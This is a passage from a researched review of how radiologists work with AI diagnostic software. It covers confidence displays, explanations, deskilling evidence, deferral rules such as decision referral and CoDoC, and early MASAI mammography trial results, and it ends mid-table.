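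Only 3.8% of patients had a repeat scan, and they are unlikely to be typical, since doctors usually have a reason to scan someone again. The percentages and test statistics imply that the two groups contained only 48 and 26 patients. A clot can also dissolve, especially with treatment, or form after the first scan. Even when the radiologist and the software both found a clot the first time, they both found one in only 36% of the repeat scans. A negative second scan is therefore weak evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong.

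### Showing the AI's confidence

Any remedy has to make radiologists reject more wrong advice without making them reject more correct advice. One proposal is to display the software's confidence so that radiologists can be more skeptical when it is low, but this requires the displayed confidence to be accurate.

Even accurate figures may not be enough. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists saw a probability for every finding and became less accurate when that probability was in the middle of the range. The software presented at the RSNA conference did better by prompting radiologists to use their own judgement in uncertain cases, but its unusually large gain in sensitivity still needs confirmation.

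In an experiment in 2022, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, diagnosed eight chest X-rays with help from a simulated AI system. Its advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, and came with a confidence figure between 65% and 94%. The physicians didn't find the advice significantly more useful when the figure was higher. The researchers had chosen the figures at random, so advice with a low figure was no more likely to be wrong. The experiment therefore didn't test whether accurate figures would help physicians reject wrong advice.

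### Marks and other explanations

The same experiment compared two kinds of explanation. Some physicians saw a box around the area that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's. When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes made the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases, and those shown the typical X-ray did so in 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

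Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The boxes therefore made physicians more likely to accept right advice, but no better at rejecting wrong advice. That can still be worthwhile. In this experiment, where the advice was right three times out of four, boxes led to about five more correct diagnoses per 100 than comparison images did. Every group saw explanations, so the result doesn't show whether either kind was better than none.

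An explanation can even reveal the software's mistake without helping the doctor. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised experiment in which hospital clinicians judged whether patients' breathing problems came from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models, and the explanations showed that these models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

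The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Biased AI advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when it came without explanations and by 9.1 points when it came with them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out that explanations restored up to 7 points of accuracy. None of the participants were recruited as radiologists, who might have realised sooner that bone density has little to do with pneumonia.

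Radiologists did benefit from explanations in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, one group with AI that explained its answers and the other with AI that didn't. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups had a disease detection rate of 90.4%. If this rate is the same as sensitivity, explanations must have raised specificity from about 68% to 77%. Radiologists would then have raised fewer false alarms without missing more lesions, as we would expect if explanations helped them dismiss the AI's false alarms.

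Other studies found little or no gain in accuracy from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI. Adding a map of the important areas raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain. Many studies measure trust instead. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* reviewed seven studies of medical imaging and found that explanations increased perceived trust in four. Greater trust is not necessarily good, because it may also lead doctors to accept more of the software's mistakes.

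In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, heat maps roughly halved how often radiologists followed wrong advice, which is still the clearest evidence that explanations help them reject it. The mixed results make more sense if an explanation helps only when it is easier to check than the diagnosis. Radiologists can easily dismiss a mark on a fold of normal tissue, but if the software marks the right lesion and misclassifies it, the mark won't reveal the mistake.

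Radiologists described this limit in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI that judges how far a cancer has spread. Explanations that highlighted individual lesions let them check whether each lesion was real, but not whether the AI had used the lesions correctly to determine the stage. They most trusted a different kind of explanation because it resembled clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort to use.

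The form of the explanation also matters with language models. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 physicians to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and the most appropriate reliance. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This may be because doctors can compare individual claims in the reasoning with the image, whereas a list only makes the wrong answer look like one of several sensible options.

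None of these explanations gives much help when the software misses a cancer completely, because there is no mark to check.

### Reading first and seeing the AI afterwards

A radiologist who records her diagnosis before seeing the AI's has to search the image without its influence, and she then has her own opinion to compare with its advice. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, recording a diagnosis first hardly reduced how often radiologists followed wrong advice. In the 2022 experiment, physicians had to open each X-ray before they saw the advice, but they didn't have to commit to a diagnosis. They still got only about a quarter of the cases right when the advice was wrong.

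Reading a scan before seeing the software's answer doesn't help a radiologist decide which answer to trust when the two disagree. If she knows the software is usually more accurate than she is, she may reasonably change her answer, including in some cases where she was right. To protect patients, a department could send disagreements to a second radiologist who hasn't seen either answer.

Recording radiologists' first readings also helps the department find out whether they are learning when to rely on AI. Once the correct diagnoses are known, it can count how often radiologists changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the AI's result, and how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one. In the lung-clot study, the alerts nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, but nobody recorded what the radiologist thought before the alert appeared.

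### Changing the cut-off

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* warns that too many false alarms can undermine trust in a system. A hospital can reduce false alarms by setting the software to flag only the most suspicious scans. Radiologists would then waste less time on harmless findings and have more reason to take each alarm seriously.

But changing the cut-off also changes how many flags a radiologist should reject. In research that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite, programs that detect lung clots had an average sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86%. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them with clots, such a program would flag 88 patients with clots and 126 without, so a perfect radiologist would reject 59% of the flags. Suppose a stricter cut-off produced 80 correct flags and 10 false ones. The radiologist should then reject only 11%. If she kept rejecting flags at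 the old rate, she would dismiss many real clots. If the hospital later returned to the lenient cut-off, habits learned with the strict one would make her accept far too many false flags.

The stricter cut-off would also leave 20 clots unflagged instead of 12, and radiologists may take the absence of a flag as reassurance. In an experiment described in the same review, 30 radiologists and residents looked for cancerous nodules on 120 chest X-rays. The more accurate AI improved their performance more but also made them more likely to accept its suggestions, which suggests that the absence of a flag would reassure radiologists more if the software were better. A hospital should therefore test a new cut-off with radiologists using the software, and count their misses as well as the software's.

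### Training and feedback

Teaching radiologists about a program's known failures should work best when the failures look distinctive. A radiologist who knows that a program flags surgical staples as bleeding can recognise that false alarm at once. But if a program misses faint tumours, she would learn only to look for faint tumours, which she was already supposed to do.

Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, recommends that trainees discuss cases the AI got wrong and learn which patients and images its developers used. This is sensible, but Wu offers no trial showing that it works. General instruction is probably not enough. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment and the doctors in the AI literacy trial had all received some instruction and still used the AI's advice badly, though neither experiment had an untrained group for comparison.

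Feedback on patients' outcomes could teach radiologists more, because it would show them which of their own decisions to follow or reject the AI were wrong. They get little of it in ordinary work. If a radiologist sees seven flags a year and about 15% are false, she meets about one false alarm a year and would need a long career to learn what the false alarms have in common. The whole department saw about 6,700 flags in the AI period, of which about 1,000 would be false at the same error rate, so it would make more sense to pool the cases and teach from them.

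The feedback radiologists do get can also mislead them. If a radiologist accepts an AI's false alarm for a lung clot, the patient takes blood thinners and usually recovers, which makes the decision look correct even though she would have recovered without them. In breast screening, false alarms come to light much sooner than missed cancers, so radiologists who learn only from early feedback will learn much more about false alarms than about misses.

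Martin's finding that better-calibrated radiologists gain more from AI suggests that feedback on their own unaided accuracy might also help. A hospital could test this by randomly choosing which radiologists receive regular feedback, then comparing how often each group accepts correct AI advice and rejects incorrect advice. If it measured only agreement with the AI, it might mistake more deference for better judgement.

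### Does using AI weaken unaided skill?

A radiologist can catch the software's mistakes only if she can still read the image without it. Deskilling, the loss of a skill from leaving the work to a machine, would therefore make it harder for her to know when to rely on AI. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

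Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect these growths. The AI then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after.

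The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall of 6.0 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The two periods involved different patients, who were not randomly assigned. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients in each period. Sánchez also mentions seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

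According to The Hospitalist, detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. The researchers found this surprising, but chance may partly explain it. A centre with an unusually good three months tends to do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. The missing growths may therefore have been mostly less dangerous, although advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate change. The doctors may also have kept their skills but searched less carefully on days without AI because they were used to its help. In that case, they could recover quickly once they noticed.

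A later study in Norway found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

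| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. Once the researchers accounted for differences between individual doctors, the inexperienced group's detection rate after AI was removed was almost the same as before they used it.

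This is better evidence about lasting loss of skill, because the doctors worked without AI for a whole period instead of alternating between working with and without it. But it doesn't refute the Polish result. The confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest polyps, which may be the ones that doctors in Poland had stopped finding.

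There is very little direct evidence about radiologists. Sánchez searched for studies of how clinicians perform without AI after getting used to it, and the only direct evidence found was the Polish colonoscopy study. The lung-clot study doesn't provide this evidence because it doesn't test radiologists without the software after they had started using it. The colonoscopy findings may not apply to radiologists, because a doctor doing a colonoscopy has to steer the camera and expose the bowel wall before the AI can mark anything, while a radiologist and her software start with the same complete image.

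### Training new radiologists

Trainees could be worse affected than experienced radiologists, because they may never acquire the skill that others risk losing. Wu calls this "never-skilling". A resident learns to search a brain scan partly by finding bleeding herself, or by missing it and having a senior colleague point it out. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes that an alert that moves the scan to the top of the queue has already signalled to her that something is there. She can still learn what bleeding looks like, but she gets less practice in finding it.

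AI may also help residents learn. It can mark a subtle finding that a resident and her busy supervisor would both have missed, and she may then recognise the next one unaided. Wu suggests that it could also analyse thousands of a resident's readings and identify the mistakes she keeps making, which no single teacher could do.

The small studies of colonoscopy trainees give no clear sign of harm. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. In the Norwegian study, the inexperienced doctors did no worse after the AI was gone. But they had gained more than a year of practice by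 then, and the study had no comparison group that trained for the same time without AI, so we can't know whether they would otherwise have improved.

Wu recommends that trainees read some images before they see the AI's assessment. This makes them practise searching the images themselves, even if it does little to stop them following wrong advice. It would also let departments measure how AI affects training without withholding it from any patient, because trainees would still see its result before the report became final. A department could score the first readings against later biopsies and follow-up, and compare these trainees with others who see the AI's assessment from the start. Both groups would also need occasional tests without AI, because trainees may search less hard when they know the software will soon check their work.

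## When should AI, a radiologist or both read a case?

A hospital can benefit from AI even if its radiologists never learn to use AI advice well. It can let the software decide some cases alone, give others to radiologists who don't see the software's answer, and have the two work together only when that improves the diagnosis. To divide the cases this way, the hospital has to know which ones each of them reads better.

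### Two conditions for complementarity

A radiologist and an AI system together can outperform the better of the two only if each is right about some cases that the other gets wrong, and there is a way to identify those cases before anyone knows the correct diagnosis.

In an invented example, the AI is wrong on 80 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the radiologist is wrong on 120, and both are wrong on 40. They therefore disagree on 120 cases, and the AI is right in 80 of those. An arbitrator who settled every disagreement correctly would make only 40 mistakes. One who tossed a coin would make 100 on average, which is worse than using the AI alone. To beat the AI, the arbitrator has to settle more than 80 of the 120 disagreements correctly, because always siding with the AI would get 80 right.

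The first condition often holds, as it did in the Seoul study of breast cancer survivors. The second is harder to meet. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers rules that combine each party's stated probability into a single verdict. It proves that a rule that must be reliable whoever the parties are must in effect always follow the same party. Even near certainty isn't enough reason to follow the other party, because some parties are nearly certain and wrong. Putting one party in charge of only the obvious cases could still work.

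A hospital can combine AI and radiologists more easily when it knows more about both, so it needs records of how its own software and radiologists have performed on the same images.

### How human–AI teams have performed

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews, and the participants included doctors, students and online workers.

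On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is demanding, since chance makes whichever did better in an experiment look slightly better than it is. Still, most hospitals would want a team to pass it, because otherwise they could use the better of the two alone.

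The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers had used the same experimental design for several tasks, two of which show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
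| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. There may also be a simpler reason. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, and someone in that position can worsen a strong program's results more easily than a weak program can worsen theirs.

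If radiologists follow this pattern, asking one to approve every AI reading will reduce accuracy on any task the software now does better. But the analysis provides little evidence about dividing the work, because only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. On average, these teams beat the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.22 standard deviations. The confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the teams could have been considerably better or considerably worse.

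Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 171 results that included the AI alone, teams did worse than the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations, so newer AI hasn't removed the problem. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, a pattern that had not been significant in 2024. The researchers call this finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

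### Who should advise whom?

In nearly all of these experiments, the AI advised a human, who made the decision. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) also tested the reverse, with the radiologist advising and the AI deciding, in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*. Eleven consultant radiologists from London hospitals each looked at 100 MRI scans of patients with brain tumours, taken before the patients received contrast dye. They predicted whether a tumour would light up after the dye was injected, which happened in half of the cases.

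| Who decided | Balanced accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 | 0.658 to 0.739 |
| Radiologist with AI support | 0.743 | 0.711 to 0.775 |
| AI alone | 0.824 | 0.774 to 0.874 |
| AI with radiologist support | 0.841 | 0.791 to 0.891 |

The first three rows fit the meta-analysis. The AI was better than the radiologists, who improved with its advice but still did worse than the AI alone. The fourth row appears to show complementarity, but the gain is small. At the reported sensitivity and specificity, the AI would get about two more scans right in every 100 with a radiologist's help, and the confidence intervals for the AI with and without that help overlap almost completely.

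The task also favoured the AI. It had trained on scans from 9,980 patients to make this exact prediction, which radiologists don't normally have to make because they can look at the scan taken after the injection. The result therefore doesn't show that AI should make the final decision in ordinary tumour diagnosis.

The finding about the AI's confidence is more useful for dividing cases. Its confidence was 10 out of 10 for every prediction it got wrong, so a hospital that called in a radiologist only when this AI's confidence was low would have caught none of its mistakes. After the system took in the radiologist's prediction and how sure she was, its average confidence fell to 6.7 when it was wrong and 8.4 when it was right. This made its confidence a better guide to whether it was right, but required a radiologist to read every scan.

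### How deferral works

Under a deferral rule, an AI system decides some cases and passes the rest to a human. The simplest rules use only the suspicion score that the software already gives each image. Developers collect past cases for which they know the score, the radiologist's reading and the true diagnosis. For each range of scores, they then work out whether patients would have been better off with the software's verdict or the radiologist's.

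In this invented example, the software labels a mammogram positive if its score is above 0.5. The table shows 100 past mammograms with scores around 0.6 and 100 with scores around 0.95.

| Score | Women with cancer | Cancers radiologists missed | Healthy women | Healthy women radiologists cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 90 | 70 |
| About 0.95 | 80 | 8 | 20 | 12 |

For mammograms with a score of 0.6, radiologists would prevent 70 false alarms but miss two cancers. If the hospital considers a missed cancer as bad as 20 false alarms, the two misses count as 40 false alarms, so the radiologists should read these cases. At 0.95, radiologists would prevent 12 false alarms but miss eight cancers, which count as 160 false alarms, so these cases should be left to the software.

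For scores that the software calls positive, the rule is to defer if

*H* > *w* × *M*

where *H* is the number of healthy women radiologists would clear, *M* is the number of cancers they would miss, and *w* is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed cancer. For scores that the software calls negative, the hospital compares the cancers radiologists would find with the healthy women they would call back.

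Such a rule treats all images with the same score alike. A radiologist might be better at reading an image of a breast with surgical scars, but the rule doesn't account for the scars unless they affect the score.

### Decision referral in breast screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a rule with two cut-offs for the AI's score. Mammograms scoring below the lower cut-off counted as normal, those above the upper one counted as suspicious, and a radiologist decided the rest. The researchers chose the cut-offs on one set of German mammograms and tested them on others, including 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training images.

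| At the two new sites | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average single radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The software was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the combination was better than either because the software's errors were concentrated in cases where its confidence was low. Where its confidence was high, its AUC was 0.982 and it outperformed the radiologists. It correctly cleared 63% of all examinations. At the cancer rate in PRAIM, decision referral would find about 1.5 more cancers and cause about 100 fewer false alarms per 10,000 women than a single radiologist.

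A screening programme can move the cut-offs to suit its priorities. At one of the other settings, the software cleared 73.8% of examinations with about the same sensitivity as a radiologist and fewer false alarms. Another setting raised sensitivity to 93.3%, but specificity fell to 91.0% and the software cleared only 44.5% of examinations.

This was a simulation that used stored images and past readings, and it assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification by the software. In the clinical version that Leibig and colleagues propose, a radiologist would receive normal reports already filled in, and would see a warning if she cleared a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious. She could correct the software's mistakes but could also reject its correct warnings, as radiologists did in the experiments on AI advice.

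The test set included only cancers that screening had found, so the study can't show how many interval cancers the software would also have cleared. The comparison was with one radiologist, although German screening uses double reading. Vara, which makes the software, paid for the study and employed several of the researchers.

### CoDoC

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) answered some of these objections with CoDoC, a system developed mainly at Google. Nature Medicine published the study in 2023. CoDoC works with existing software from any manufacturer because it needs only the software's score.

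When a hospital has very few past cancers from which to learn a rule, many different cut-offs fit them equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the data, so that a cancer with a score of 0.62 also counts as some evidence about scores of 0.60 and 0.64. Smoothing made almost no difference when there were plenty of past cases, but it worked better than searching for cut-offs directly in an American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

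The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England. The researchers counted every cancer that a biopsy confirmed within 39 months, including those that screening had missed. This makes all the sensitivities look low compared with those in the German study.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
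| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

CoDoC found as many cancers as double reading, with fewer false alarms and a third of the human work. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false alarms, but the specificities in the table give about 20%.

The software was less accurate at an American hospital whose patients it hadn't trained on. After training on 8,783 local examinations, including 139 with cancer, CoDoC passed about half of new cases to a radiologist. The combination was still better than the radiologists alone. In the English data, CoDoC also sent radiologists more of the mammograms of women over 70, for whom the software raised too many false alarms, even though CoDoC never received their ages. For these women, it recovered much of the lost accuracy but did not outperform the radiologist.

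In the most informative test, Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh, where five commercial programs and a group of radiologists had each judged who needed a tuberculosis test. Deferral reduced unnecessary tests for three of the programs but didn't help the two most accurate. To see whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers let the system defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the same cases they tested it on. Even with this unfair advantage, it hardly improved on the software alone.

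The radiologists may still have been right about some people whom those two programs got wrong. But the scores didn't identify those people, so the second condition for complementarity failed. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays radiologists to read the cases its software rates as uncertain.

Other researchers have since applied the idea to CT scans of the liver. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that grades scarring and needs a radiologist for only 8 to 26% of patients. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the software was better at early scarring. Doctors would recognise this distinction between stages, which makes the division of work easier to explain and check.

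### Counting the cost of a radiologist's time

A rule that always picks the more accurate option may send a case to a radiologist for a tiny gain. Agarwal and colleagues included the cost of her time when they used their chest X-ray experiment to calculate who should read what. For each AI prediction, there were three options: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The best option is the one with the lowest value of

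*m* × (expected diagnostic loss) + (cost of human time)

- The expected diagnostic loss is the average harm from wrong decisions when the AI gives that prediction. A missed finding counts as 1 and a false alarm as about half, which is how the radiologists' own decisions weighed them.
- The cost of a missed finding in dollars is *m*. Nobody knows the right figure, so the researchers tried a wide range.
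- Human time costs $10 per case, roughly what they had paid the radiologists. The AI's reading is free.

If a radiologist's reading costs $10 and a missed finding costs $*m*, the reading is worth paying for when it reduces the expected loss, measured in missed findings per case, by more than 10/*m*. It therefore has to prevent the equivalent of more than one missed finding in every ten cases if a missed finding costs $100, but only more than one in every 1,000 if it costs $10,000.

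For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, Agarwal and colleagues report that the AI should decide almost every case when a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases go to radiologists, but even when money hardly matters, they are involved in only 51% of cases. In most of those, they should not see the AI's prediction. Compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case, the most accurate division would reduce diagnostic losses and save $4.90 per case.

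Cases rarely go to a radiologist with AI support because radiologists combined the AI's predictions badly with their own judgement. When the predictions did help them, the AI alone usually did even better. Radiologists working without AI did best on cases where its prediction was uncertain. An ideal reasoner with the same information would have used the AI's prediction in many more cases. The result could therefore change if radiologists got better at using the predictions, and it is not an argument against teaching them to do so.

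The calculation covers one finding at a time. A chest X-ray can show dozens, and if the AI is confident that there is no opacity but unsure about a fracture, a radiologist has to open the image anyway. The saving would then be much smaller than $4.90. The calculation is more realistic for breast screening, which looks for one disease.

The division of labour also depends on the software and the people using it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat AI advice as independent of what they already know. In this model, whether the advice helps them, harms them or makes them unnecessary depends on how capable the AI is and how much its information overlaps with theirs. A hospital would therefore have to work out the division again after a major software update.

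Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method for predicting how well people would perform under untried arrangements for working with AI. It uses measured performance rather than a model of how people reason, and allows for people making less effort when the AI is confident. The August 2026 version describes a test of the method on online fact-checking, not medical images. People did make less effort when the AI was confident, and they gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated their own accuracy.

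For fact-checking, the best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest along with its prediction. Showing them the prediction added a negligible benefit, so there is little conflict with the chest X-ray result, in which radiologists did better on uncertain cases without it. In both studies, most of the improvement came from letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about. Each hospital can test whether to show radiologists the prediction in the other cases.

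### Separate roles for radiologists and AI

The physician Eric Topol and the Harvard AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar draw a broader conclusion from results like these. In an editorial described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), they argue for role separation, which means giving AI and radiologists different cases or different steps instead of having both judge the same thing together. They propose three forms:

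- AI first: the software does the opening part of the work, such as summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- Doctor first: the radiologist interprets the images, and the software then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- Case allocation: the software handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could switch between having AI read first and having doctors read first. In one example, a trauma centre has AI read chest X-rays first overnight and has doctors read first when they are teaching residents.

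Only case allocation has much support from the studies of deferral. The two sequential forms divide the work by step, and an error in the first step can carry over into the second. If the software's summary leaves out a patient's melanoma, a radiologist who relies on it may dismiss a lung nodule she would otherwise have taken seriously, and she has no reason to search the records for something she doesn't know is missing. When the radiologist goes first, the software can't influence her reading of the image, but it also can't catch a cancer she overlooked.

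One weakness of case allocation is that nobody looks at the images the software clears. Another is the third group of cases, which radiologists and AI share. Rajpurkar says that radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves. Role separation is supposed to remove that difficulty, but radiologists would still face it in the shared cases.

Rajpurkar also co-authored Agarwal's chest X-ray study, so the editorial is not independent support for the study's result. He and Topol present their proposal as a framework to test, and call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. Rajpurkar says that no AI can yet do the range of work a senior resident does.

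### An example with 1,000 cases

In an invented example, software sorts 1,000 cases into three groups, and the hospital knows how often each way of reading them leads to a wrong diagnosis.

| What the AI calls the case | Cases | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly normal | 700 | 1% (7 errors) | 2% (14) | 1.5% (10.5) |
| Uncertain | 200 | 25% (50) | 15% (30) | 18% (36) |
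| Clearly abnormal | 100 | 8% (8) | 10% (10) | 7% (7) |
| All cases | 1,000 | 65 errors | 54 errors | 53.5 errors |

If the hospital has to treat all cases the same way, radiologists should read with AI, but this is hardly better than reading alone. If it can choose for each group, AI alone should read the clearly normal cases, a radiologist alone the uncertain ones, and both together the clearly abnormal ones. That gives 7 + 30 + 7 = 44 errors, and radiologists read 300 cases instead of 1,000.

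The AI improves the result even though it makes more errors overall than the radiologist. It doesn't matter much who reads the clearly abnormal cases. If the AI read those alone as well, there would be 45 errors and only 200 human readings. Having radiologists read them, at $10 a reading, means the hospital pays $1,000 to prevent one error. Since the AI classifies all these cases as abnormal, its errors there are false alarms, and a further test might rule them out for less.

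Counting all errors equally can hide a worse result for patients. Every case the AI wrongly calls clearly normal is a missed diagnosis, so all seven of its errors in that group are misses. The radiologist's 14 errors include false alarms. If ten of them were false alarms, she would have missed only four patients, and giving the AI these cases would reduce errors but leave three more people undiagnosed. The hospital should therefore weigh misses and false alarms separately, as both CoDoC and the calculation by Agarwal and colleagues do.

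The plan also fails if the AI's confidence is misleading. Suppose a new scanner makes some abnormalities harder for the software to detect but not for radiologists. The software still labels 700 cases clearly normal but is now wrong about 3% of them, so it makes 21 errors in that group instead of seven. The total rises from 44 to 58, which is more than radiologists would make reading everything alone. The plan loses its advantage over unaided radiologists once the error rate in this group passes about 2.4%. Dividing the cases by confidence would have failed from the start with the brain-tumour AI, which was fully confident in all its mistakes.

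The other danger is that radiologists may read differently once the easy cases are gone. The 15% error rate for uncertain cases comes from radiologists who read them among hundreds of normal ones. If reading only difficult images all day tires them and the rate rises to 20%, they make 40 errors in that group instead of 30. The total is then 54, the same as if they had read all 1,000 cases alone.

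Radiologists could also miss fewer cancers if software removed normal images, because cancer would be more common among the rest. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed fewer cancers when cancers were common. But radiologists might also raise more false alarms, particularly if they know that the software has already removed the easy cases. In Leibig and colleagues' simulation, however, cancer was about as common in the cases left to radiologists as in the whole population, presumably because the software had taken the most suspicious mammograms as well as the normal ones. In the clinical version Leibig and colleagues propose, radiologists would read the suspicious mammograms too, so they would see cancer more often than they are used to.

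Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation doesn't allow for such changes. The simulations of decision referral and CoDoC don't either, because they reuse readings that radiologists made while seeing the full range of cases. To find out how radiologists read the harder mix of cases, a hospital has to give them that mix long enough for them to get used to it, then compare their diagnoses with later biopsies and follow-up.

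## What happened when AI took over part of the reading?

Screening programmes in several countries have changed who reads which mammograms and followed what happened to the women. The results are good when a radiologist still looks at every mammogram. The evidence on images that no radiologist looks at is weaker, because most of it comes from calculating what would have happened if no radiologist had looked.

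### The MASAI trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to screening with AI or to standard double reading. The women did not know which group they were in.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI group worked. Transpara, a commercial program, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the researchers told them to switch on the marks for suspicious areas only at the end of their reading. The program also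 labelled about 1% of mammograms as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall the women concerned unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in the Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with those in the earlier report.

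| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
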